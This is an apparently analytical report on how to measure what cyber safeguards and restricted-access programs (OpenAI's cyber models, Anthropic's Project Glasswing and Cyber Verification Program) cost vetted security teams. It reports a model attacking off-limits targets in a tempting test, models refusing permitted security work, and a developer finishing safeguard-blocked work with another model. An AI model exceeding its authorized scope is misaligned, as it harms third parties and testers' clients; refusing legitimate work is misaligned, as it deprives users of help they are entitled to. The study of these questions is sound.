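- On a test of finding flaws and writing them up, it did worse than Sol. OpenAI believes the reason is that its reports are sometimes shorter and less detailed.
- On ExploitBench, Sol in Blue came first with the usual limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens. With 600 turns the gap narrowed.

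So the second term is negative on some tasks. A security team that moved from Blue to Red might get more answers but worse reports, and the change in its output would then understate how much it had lost to Sol's refusals. The result could also depend on how many tokens and turns the team allows, since GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens and came closer to Sol on ExploitBench when it had more turns.

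The ExploitBench result is also surprising because Sol in Blue did best on a benchmark that consists entirely of writing exploits, yet declined 98% of the requests in the completion test. It evidently doesn't refuse requests just because they involve exploits. Perhaps a clear task in a controlled test environment looks less suspicious than a bare request for attack code. If so, a professional who sets up a project carefully may meet far fewer refusals than the completion rate implies.

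Legitimate users also lose more from refusals as models become more skilled. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, against a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol's q₀ is close to zero for this task, so a penetration tester would gain almost nothing from having its safeguards lifted, but lifting them on GPT-6.2 Astra could allow the tester to succeed instead of fail. An estimate of the loss made in August may therefore be far too low for December's models, even if the completion rates haven't changed.

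GPT-6 Cyber adds a third change, new training in staying within limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model that finds flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Irregular, an AI security lab, found its skills broadly comparable to Astra's, but better on long tasks with many steps. The two models are therefore closer in skill than earlier pairs, but the new training could also affect results.

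### What a completed request is worth

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the jump to 95% as a change in compliance rather than intelligence. That fits the test, since an answer may count as completed even if its code doesn't run. Penligent, a security vendor, distinguishes four levels of evidence and places the completion rate mainly at the lowest. The highest level requires showing that someone can use the flaw to do real damage, under controlled conditions and with realistic defenses switched on.

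Even a working exploit has no defensive value until somebody acts on it. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could have combined. Google issued a fix. The researchers also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, but according to The Next Web, these are still in a disclosure process that outsiders can't see. If the maintainers could patch only 20 a month, patching 400 would take 20 months, and finding 800 wouldn't make users any safer during that time.

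These finds also don't show what access is worth to vetted users. OpenAI employees ran the model, and they may have had more computing power and inside knowledge than vetted users have. The announcement doesn't describe a search of the same software with Sol, which might have found many of the same flaws.

A completed request can also do harm, which the completion rate doesn't subtract. Riley describes a test in which OpenAI gave models a difficult assignment surrounded by easy targets that were off limits. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of the graded runs, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. The setup was meant to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But a penetration tester whose contract covers one server could be in serious trouble if the model breaks into another.

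### Partner testimonials

Lost time is closer to what users care about than completion rates are, and the August announcement contains one statement about it. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that previous models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Atkinson is well placed to judge the work, and his report is evidence that the model can save a skilled team a lot of time on at least some jobs.

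Atkinson's statement doesn't measure how much safeguards hinder researchers, though. It compares the model with unnamed earlier ones, so the improvement includes everything OpenAI changed between them. Atkinson mentions better reasoning and better tracking of complex problems first, then says fewer refusals helped researchers "preserve momentum". Sol in Blue might have finished the same job. The "weeks of intermittent effort" could also mean 100 hours or five, and Atkinson doesn't say how many other problems SpecterOps tried without success.

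The statements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk in OpenAI's May announcement are weaker evidence. Cisco and SentinelOne say that GPT-5.5 helps them investigate threats faster, and Intel "looks forward" to working with OpenAI. None of them compares the same work with and without lighter safeguards. OpenAI also chose whom to quote, and it had little reason to pick a partner that had noticed no difference. Some partners also have a commercial interest. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* lists Cisco among the companies that may build OpenAI's models into their security products, so Cisco benefits if customers think highly of those models.

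SpecterOps could make its testimonial more useful with little extra work by listing the jobs it attempted in a month, the hours each took, and which ones Sol in Blue had declined. The list would still describe only one company, but it would separate refusals from differences in skill.

### Government involvement in choosing partners

The early partners were also an unusual group. The Next Web reports that OpenAI released Sol first to 20 "government-approved partners" in June. The article doesn't explain what the approval involved, so officials may have chosen the companies themselves or only cleared a list that OpenAI had drawn up.

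These were the first users of Sol. The early testers of GPT-5.6-Cyber may have been different companies, since OpenAI calls them only "trusted customer partners".

If officials influenced the choice of partners, they probably favored familiar companies that protect important systems. Such companies tend to have experienced staff and good tools, so selection bias would probably inflate the model's apparent effect. Results from 20 well-connected partners are also a poor basis for predicting what a hospital's two-person security team would gain.

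Only selected partners had Sol after the June release, so there was also no obvious comparison group of standard users working with it under normal safeguards. The wider launch in July made that comparison possible, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described safeguards for using the models "at scale". By then the partners had several weeks' more practice with Sol, which would give them an advantage even under identical safeguards.

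Researchers can sometimes correct for selection if they know how participants were chosen. This may be hard to find out for government-backed access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* concerns a "trusted partner" program that lets companies use the most advanced models before their public release. If researchers don't know why one company got in and a similar one didn't, they can't tell whether comparing the two is fair.

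## Project Glasswing: many findings and no comparison group

In April 2026, two months before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Members of this program, called Project Glasswing, have since reported more than 100,000 software flaws. These counts come from security teams doing their own work, so they come closer to measuring lost output than completion rates or benchmark scores do. However, no matching count exists for similar teams that worked without the model.

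### Who got in and what they received

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new members or their countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity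 program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. In October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into its expanded Cyber Verification Program.

Members received much more than access to the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 organizations shared them equally. Members also had tools for mapping a codebase, running helper agents, sorting the results and writing reports. They exchanged methods and worked with outside firms to check what the model found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked directly with Anthropic to test the model.

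Admission therefore changed the model, the budget and the tools at once. Outsiders' access also changed on June 9. Until then, standard users had no version of Mythos, so any gap between members and outsiders reflected the withholding of a whole model. After that date, outsiders could use Fable 5 with its classifiers. A total for April to July combines both periods, so it can't show how much the classifiers alone hindered anyone.

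### From 10,000 flaws to 129,000

Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), was published on May 22 and covers the program's first weeks. Most members had each found hundreds of flaws rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several members told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

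The October figures are much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found 5,500 more in its own scans of open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 flaws were rated critical or high.

The May figure of 10,000 isn't comparable to the later figure of 129,000 because it counts only serious flaws. Serious flaws rose from about 10,000 to about 33,000, while the program grew from 50 members to 200 and the period covered more than doubled. The number of serious flaws per member per month may well have fallen.

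The count of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey that only some members answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, or about 645,000 flaws. Multiplying by five would be right if a fifth of the members had answered and the rest had found as many flaws each. But members with impressive results were probably more willing to answer, in which case multiplying by five overstates the total.

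Severity ratings also tend to fall when people check them. In Anthropic's open-source scans, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. If the 33,000 ratings came from the model and held up equally well, about 20,600 serious flaws would remain. Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, are stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

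### How many flaws have been fixed

It is unknown how many of the 129,000 flaws have been fixed. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed members disclosed how many issues they had patched.

The public record of fixes covers only Anthropic's own open-source scans. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an early count of reports and fixes. The November figures appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and in *Glasswing* (2026), an article by the German technology writer Patrick Cornelißen.

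| Stage | Late May | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, although some will turn out not to be flaws. Human review is an earlier bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October.

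Garrity's employer, the security data company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Cornelißen points out that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws with a patch. The 37,966 is also a poor denominator, because it includes every suspected flaw the model reported, before anyone checked it. Of the flaws that maintainers had heard about, 12% have a patch.

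Even the 629 may not all be the result of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic (2026) defines this category only by whether a patch landed after the report went out, so it would include bugs that a maintainer was already working on.

Of the 6,376 Anthropic findings that outside firms reviewed, 94.2% were real, but these are only 17% of all candidates, and the rest may be less accurate. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones, while VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. So 24% of the 25 settled cases were real vulnerabilities. One project can't disprove an average over thousands of findings, and by then Anthropic was sending unverified reports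 to maintainers who asked for them. But the curl results suggest that the 94.2% rate doesn't apply to findings nobody has reviewed.

The open-source record is weak evidence about vetted users because Anthropic ran the scans itself and relied mostly on volunteers to patch the bugs. Members that find bugs in their own products can assign paid staff to fix them. A low patch rate in open-source projects therefore doesn't show that members gained little from access.

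### Why the totals don't measure the cost of exclusion

Anthropic picked members because many people depend on their software, so selection bias is likely to be large. Microsoft and Google have big security teams that would have found many flaws this year without Mythos, so only some of the flaws found are due to access.

The totals don't even give a usable rate of flaws per member. The average would be 3,225 if 40 members answered the survey and 1,075 if 120 did. The cost per flaw is also uncertain. If members spent all $100 million in credits finding the 129,000 flaws, the average would be about $775 per flaw, but they may have used fewer credits or paid for additional usage themselves. Staff time spent checking the results could easily have cost more than the credits.

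Another difficulty is that the first months of a program like this probably produce the most findings, because members had a large stock of old code that no model this capable had ever searched. The launch announcement mentions a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If a product had 1,000 hidden flaws and each month's search found half of those that remained, the team would find 500 in the first month, 250 in the second, and 938 in total by the end of the fourth. Someone who extended that total to a full year would predict about 2,800, when only 62 were left to find. Real counts wouldn't drop this fast, because new code keeps adding flaws.

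The 150 organizations that joined in June could have served as a comparison group for the first 50. Anthropic chose both groups because their software is important, and the later group worked without Mythos in April and May. Researchers could have used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. If the first members went from finding 20 flaws a month to 200, and the future members went from 10 to 30, the estimated effect would be 180 − 20 = 160 more flaws a month.

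This would require monthly counts for both groups from before April, which Anthropic's updates don't contain. The groups also differ in ways that could affect the trend. A water utility maintains different kinds of code from a browser maker, and it may respond differently to months of news about AI finding flaws.

### Mozilla's results with two models

Mozilla published counts of Firefox bugs fixed after searches with two models, so comparing them avoids differences between organizations. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the announcement. A scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. After an early version of Mythos Preview searched the browser, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities, about twelve times as many.

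The product and the company were the same both times, and much of the security team presumably was too, so selection bias in the usual sense can't explain the increase. Mythos also had a slight disadvantage because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus found.

Several other things may have changed between the scans. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* (2026) describes the first scan's scope as "more modest", at nearly 6,000 C++ files. If the second scan covered four times as much code, Opus might have found 88 bugs at the same rate, and Mythos's advantage would shrink from twelvefold to threefold. Mozilla's team also had more practice by the second scan and may have used more computing power.

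The two counts might not measure the same thing either. Fourteen of the 22 earlier bugs were high-severity. The news article *Mozilla* notes that Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, did not detail the severity of the 271. If a tenth of them were high-severity, Mythos would have found 27 such bugs, about twice the 14 that Opus found.

The main limitation is that Mozilla compared two models with different abilities. Anthropic planned to introduce stronger cyber safeguards only with a later version of Opus, so refusals by Opus 4.6 probably explain little of the gap. The comparison is evidence that withholding a more capable model can deprive users of significant benefits, but it has little bearing on how much classifiers hinder someone who can already use that model.

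The comparison with Opus 4.6 also overstates what outsiders lacked later in the program. By May they had Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so Opus 4.6 fairly represented what they could use only at the start.

### Finding the same flaws with public models

If outsiders can find the same flaws with publicly available models, exclusion harms them less. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks they can. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but the short post includes no test results.

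A convincing test would give a public model the same unpatched code and the same budget, with no hint about where the flaw is. A model that recognizes a flaw in 20 selected lines might not find it among millions. The test would also need to count false alarms and use a model trained before the flaw became public, since a later model might have memorized it.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 come fairly close to this design, since they had different models search the same open-source projects for unknown flaws. Opus 4.8 found at least one crash in about three-quarters as many projects as Mythos 5 did. But a project with one crash counts as much as a project with 50, so Mythos could have found many times more flaws without this measure reflecting it. Opus was also far worse at turning crashes into working exploits.

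Anthropic partly agrees with Schneier. Its May update says that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. These patches show that outsiders could find plenty with the tools they had, but not whether Mythos would have found ten times more in the same code.

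VulnCheck's counts also support this. Todd reports that the company identified 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered by AI in the first half of 2026, and that by September it had attributed 300 to Anthropic or Glasswing. Even if all 300 date from the first half of the year, at least 761 were attributed to neither. Some of the other finders may also have used restricted models, and members don't always credit Glasswing for flaws they fix in their own products.

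The most direct evidence would be cases where two parties found the same flaw. Anthropic's ledger lists duplicates, but Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, so these entries show only that Claude reported the same bug twice. VulnCheck misreads the rise in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that others were finding the flaws first.

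Garrity's September analysis has better evidence. He found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but it covers only flaws whose details were public by then, and more overlaps could emerge as Anthropic reveals the rest. Where outsiders do find the same flaw a few months later, exclusion has only delayed their discovery, though the delay could still matter a great deal if an attacker finds the flaw in the meantime.

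### Benefits and costs for outsiders

A fix in Windows or Firefox protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they belong to Glasswing. Anthropic counts on this effect and chose members whose code many other organizations use. But the effect makes a comparison between members and outsiders harder to interpret, because the outsiders benefit from the program too.

Suppose every company's network has 100 exploitable flaws, 60 in shared software and 40 in its own code. Members fix 30 of the shared flaws, and everyone installs the updates. Each member also fixes 20 flaws in its own code. Each member now has 50 flaws left, and each outsider has 70. The difference between them is 20, although the program removed 50 flaws from each member's network and 30 from each outsider's.

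The figure of 20 understates what the program as a whole achieved, but it is a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary company that only uses shared software loses by being excluded. If the excluded organization maintains software that others use, the estimate leaves out the losses of all its users. Excluding a small open-source project could therefore cause large losses even if its two maintainers would hardly notice the difference.

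The members' methods spread to outsiders, as the fixes did. By late May, Anthropic was offering the members' tools to other customers' security teams on request, and Cisco had published a specification for building a system similar to its own. Outsiders who adopted these got better results from public models, which also narrows the gap between them and the members.

Some of the effects on outsiders are harmful. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Cornelißen reports that curl now accepts reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Maintainers who spend time on false alarms have less time for real flaws that outsiders report. Published patches also show attackers where to look on machines that haven't been updated, so organizations that are slow to install updates could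 end up worse off. If outsiders become less secure for these reasons, the gap between them and members grows without members gaining anything.

### Confidentiality and delayed disclosure

American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that a nondisclosure agreement kept members from freely sharing their findings outside the program for its first six weeks. Smaller banks that ran the same software as JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named partners, depended on JPMorganChase for warnings.

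In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He said a large organization with Mythos access, for example, should be free to warn smaller hospitals or utilities with the same systems. On the day he released the letter, news broke that Anthropic had dropped the restriction, so members could now share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. Anthropic had told members about the change in the preceding days, so the published letter probably didn't cause it, although Gottheimer's office may have raised the matter earlier.

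The change probably helped outsiders, so a gap measured in April doesn't mean the same thing as one measured in June. But it didn't require members to share anything, and they still have good reasons to wait. By industry convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Details of a flaw found on July 31 might stay secret until October 29. Any count of published flaws therefore misses much of the most recent work.

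According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans to shorten this period in January 2027 to 30 days for the high and critical flaws it finds. Published counts of serious flaws may jump early that year even if nobody finds more of them.

The delay matters more because some results never become public. Companies can patch their own products without announcing it, and Cornelißen notes that such fixes never appear in Anthropic's public record. Companies also choose which results to publicize. They may stay quiet because they found only a few minor bugs, or because they found thousands of serious ones and would rather not tell their customers. Cloudflare and Mozilla did publish numbers, but there is no way to know whether those numbers are typical.

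When Anthropic adds a finding from its open-source work to the ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can read the description from the code, but once Anthropic reveals the text, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. This is a useful check on selective reporting because it makes it hard to backdate a discovery or quietly drop an embarrassing one. By November, 7,349 findings had been recorded this way. Members' own findings don't go through this system, so readers still have to take the 129,000 figure on trust, which is Schneier's other complaint about the program.

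### Are the numbers too large for selection alone?

The size of the increases gives Glasswing's supporters a good argument. Selection explains why Microsoft finds more flaws than a small company does, but not why the same team suddenly finds ten times more than it did a few months earlier. Several members reported increases of that size, and Mozilla's was even larger. Improvements in the teams' own skill over a few months can't account for that. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, disclosed 26 in a single advisory in May.

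The argument is sound within limits, since it would be very surprising if members had found as many flaws this spring with their old methods. But credits, new tools, attention from management, and a first thorough search of old code arrived with the model, and they could explain much of the increases. Suppose a team went from 20 flaws a month to 200, but would have reached 120 using Opus 4.7 with the same money, tools and staff time. Mythos then accounts for 80 of the 180 additional flaws. The 120 is invented, and Anthropic's updates don't include enough information to estimate the real number.

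The increases may also be less typical than they seem. If all of the first 50 members started from the same rate, and five had a tenfold increase while the other 45 had none, the average member would have found 1.9 times as many flaws as before. The true average is surely higher, because most members found hundreds of serious flaws each, but the increases at "several" of the 50 members are not enough to calculate it.

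The low number of attacks using these flaws doesn't show whether finding them was useful. VulnCheck attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two, or 0.5%. The rate for all AI-discovered vulnerabilities in the first half of the year was 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Some people take the low rate as evidence that the flaws were unimportant, but it would also be low if the program got them patched before attackers noticed them.

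Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Slow patching may be one reason. If the team in the example can patch only 100 flaws a month, it could not keep up with the 120 it would find with Opus, so finding more with Mythos would not increase the number of patches. The team could still benefit by choosing the 100 most serious flaws from a longer list, or by using the model to write patches faster, as many members now do.

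## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: using entry rules and queues

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams lighter safeguards on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing had no comparison group, but the merged program's published entry rules and waiting list sometimes separate similar firms for reasons that have little to do with how good the firms are.

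### The three tiers

All three tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards let through. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, gives these terms:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
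| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have basic login protections. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks, use devices the organization controls and restrict outgoing network traffic. They must then prove that they do red-team work. An in-house team does this by documenting its company's security program and showing its skill with evidence such as certificates or a redacted test report.

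A penetration testing firm needs only one of four proofs in its own name:

- a testing accreditation
- full membership in FIRST, an association of incident response teams
- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws
- a recent credit in that catalog for finding a flaw

Smaller firms with none of these can still get in if they have a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent client work.

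Applicants to the Specialized tier must show that they have permission to test critical systems, and they must explain what the Red Team tier doesn't let them do. Anthropic and the US government review the applicants together. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing's members move into this tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks. According to Todd, the safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt in every trial and stopped the Defense version in 46 of 50. They never stopped the Red Team version, which completed 34 of 50 trials, the same rate as the model without safeguards. The Defense version could have completed at most four trials, so its completion rate was at most eight percentage points above the public model's and at least 60 points below the Red Team version's. Anthropic intended these differences, since Defense isn't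 meant for attacks. The benchmark doesn't cover the malware analysis and incident response that Defense is for.

Like Anthropic's other benchmark results, these avoid selection bias but don't measure how much more a real team gets done. If a tenth of a team's work resembled the benchmark, a 60-point gain on that work would raise the team's overall success rate by about six points.

Comparing approved firms with rejected ones wouldn't settle the matter either, because rejected firms do different work. An earlier October version of the help page, also titled Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists reasons an organization might not get access: its main business may have nothing to do with defense, its customers may be mostly military or intelligence agencies, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is. A fair comparison needs firms that all qualify, or that only just miss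 qualifying.

### Comparing early and late approvals

A firm that applies for the Red Team tier and qualifies for Defense gets Defense access while it waits. For a few weeks there are therefore firms that all want Red Team access and all have Defense access, and only some of them have their Red Team approval. A researcher could use this as follows:

1. Take the teams that applied at about the same time and that Anthropic eventually approved for the Red Team tier.
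2. Record each team's output before any of them had Red Team access.
3. Record it again while some have Red Team access and the others are still waiting.
4. Subtract the change in the waiting teams from the change in the approved ones.

This is the difference-in-differences method. If early teams went from 10 confirmed exploits a month to 16 and waiting teams went from 8 to 9, the estimated effect would be 6 − 1 = 5 exploits a month. The estimate can be checked later, because the waiting teams' monthly output should also rise by about five once they are approved.

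Comparing each team before and after approval would be less reliable, because people often apply when a safeguard has just interrupted them. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a post on a German technology blog, describes one such case. Opus 5.5 flagged a coding session and handed it to Opus 4.8, although van de Meer hadn't planned any offensive work and applied to the program the same day. Output in a week like that is unusually low and would probably recover somewhat without access. A before-and-after comparison would count that recovery as an effect of access. Waiting teams applied in similar circumstances, so subtracting their change in output removes most of the recovery from the estimate.

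The method assumes that without approval, the early teams' output would have changed by as much as the waiting teams' did. The main threat to this assumption is that Anthropic doesn't process applications in random order. According to the help page, review is faster when applicants provide evidence that reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, so early approvals probably go to better-established firms. A constant advantage for these firms doesn't bias the estimate, because the method subtracts each group's starting level. But if they are also growing faster, their extra growth will look like an effect of access.

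One remedy is to compare only firms with the same kind of evidence, such as a testing accreditation. Another is to use differences in waiting time caused by the backlog. Anthropic attributes the current delays in Red Team reviews to high demand. If two similar firms apply a week apart, one before a surge in applications and one after, the first might wait two weeks and the second six, for reasons that have little to do with the firms themselves. Reviewing applications in random order would be even better.

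The method also assumes that waiting teams work as usual, but a team that expects Red Team access soon might postpone its exploit work. If the waiting teams in the example would normally have reached 11 exploits a month but postponed two, the true effect is 6 − 3 = 3, and the estimate of 5 is too high. The check on the late teams might not reveal this, because their output would also rise a lot once they got access and did the postponed work.

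Waiting teams can also use other tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude to look for simple security flaws in their own project. Claude found one before its safeguards ended the work and referred the developer to the program for exceptions. The developer finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a downloadable model. If waiting teams do the same, the comparison measures how much better Red Team access is than the best alternative, which is the right measure of lost output.

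If Anthropic meets its targets, a team gets Defense access after two days and Red Team access after 14, so such a comparison would last 12 days. A single penetration test, including the report, can easily take that long. The current delays inconvenience applicants but help researchers, since a six-week wait would leave time to compare finished work.

The two-day target for the Defense tier leaves no time for a comparison. Researchers can therefore use the queue to measure the effect of moving from Defense to Red Team, but not the effect of moving from normal safeguards to Defense, which matters to far more people. The measurement also covers only teams that applied and were accepted, so the result may not hold for teams that never apply.

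The rules have also changed since the program began. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier it qualified for. That version of the page doesn't mention access to a lower tier during the review, so some early applicants may have waited under normal safeguards. A researcher would need the date each firm got access to each tier, and would have to leave out earlier members, who moved into the new tiers without applying again.

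### The one-year rule

The rule for small testing firms has a numerical cutoff, so researchers can use a different method, regression discontinuity. A firm that registered 13 months ago is probably much like one that registered 11 months ago, but only the older firm meets the requirement. If the older firms do noticeably better, access is a plausible reason.

A researcher would plot each firm's output against its age, then fit one line through the firms under a year old and another through the firms over a year old. Both lines are extended to exactly 12 months, and the gap between them at that point is the estimate:

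jump in output = expected output just above 12 months − expected output just below 12 months

The lines are necessary because firms tend to get more done as they grow older. Comparing the two groups' averages would count this ordinary growth as an effect of the rule.

Some firms over the line won't get in, since meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and some firms under it will get in another way. The researcher therefore has to divide by the change in access:

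effect of access = jump in output / jump in the share of firms with access

If output jumps by two reports a month at the cutoff and the share of firms with Red Team access jumps from 20% to 60%, the effect of access is 2 / 0.4 = 5 reports a month. Statisticians call this version "fuzzy" regression discontinuity. It estimates the effect for firms whose access depends on the one-year rule, which may differ from the effect for large accredited firms.

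The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes at 12 months. That assumption would fail if, for example, many clients or insurers also refused to deal with firms less than a year old. A researcher could check by looking at firms of the same ages before October 2026. If output already jumped at 12 months when there was no Red Team tier, something other than access must have caused it.

The one-year rule would probably not give a usable result, because very few firms are close to the one-year cutoff. If 120 small firms applied and their ages were spread evenly over ten years, there would be one firm for each month of age, and only four would be within two months of the cutoff. Including every firm up to two years old would raise the number to 24, but would mean comparing firms that opened last week with firms that have had almost two years to find clients.

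The alternative ways to qualify are a bigger problem. A six-month-old firm can qualify with a single CVE credit, so the most skilled young firms may get access despite their age. Excluding firms with a credit would make this worse. Young firms have more reason to earn one, so those left in the sample would be unusually weak, while the older group would keep many of its good firms. The researcher should include all of them and accept a smaller jump in access, although this makes the estimate much less precise. If the share of firms with access rises by 40 points, an error of one report in the jump in output becomes an error of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 reports in the estimated effect. If the share rises by only five points, the same error becomes 20 reports.

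Firms just under the age cutoff also don't stay there for long. A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, so one that is a month too young loses Red Team access for little more than a month. Many firms will read the rule and wait until they are old enough. Those that apply just before then may be rushed or careless, which makes them a poor match for firms just over the cutoff. A researcher could avoid this problem by including all testing firms in public business registers, whether or not they applied. But many of these firms will never apply, so the jump in access at the cutoff would shrink further.

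The program's other numerical limits are even less useful. A firm with one certified tester can pay for a second person to take the exam, and a firm with two testers may be bigger. With the limit of 75 Red Team users, a company with 100 testers must leave some out, but a manager will presumably give the places to those who need them most. The others can ask a colleague with access to run something for them, so comparing the two groups would underestimate the benefit of access.

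No published study appears to have used the queue or the one-year rule. The tiers are two months old, and a study of either would need Anthropic's application records, because outsiders can't see who applied or when they got in. The queue is much more promising than the one-year rule, because every Red Team applicant passes through it, while only a few firms are near the one-year cutoff.

### Approval and use

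As with OpenAI's Daybreak, approval alone doesn't always give users access. On individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically. At organizations that use Anthropic's Enterprise plan or its Console for programmers, an administrator has to assign the tier to people or projects. In the Console, a project stays inactive until it meets the tier's security requirements. Administrators count toward the Red Team and Specialized user limits, and if an organization exceeds the limit, everyone in it loses access until the number of users is back within the limit. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days.

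The delay is longer for testing firms. Red Team approval covers work on an organization's own systems, but these firms are paid to test other organizations' systems. They need a separate approval for each service they sell, and they can apply for it only after joining the program. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in about a week. During the review, a firm's paid work shouldn't change, so a researcher who measured from the day of the first approval would underestimate the effect of access.

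Anthropic warns that classifiers and refusals may stop permitted work in every tier, even for users with active access. Some activities are prohibited for everyone, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails.

The effect of approval therefore differs from the effect of working with lighter safeguards. Suppose Anthropic approves ten teams and six of them switch the access on. If output rises by an average of three reports a month across all ten, the effect of approval is 3 reports a month per team. If the other four teams' output didn't change, the six produced all 30 additional reports, and the effect of lighter safeguards is 30 / 6 = 5 reports a month per team.

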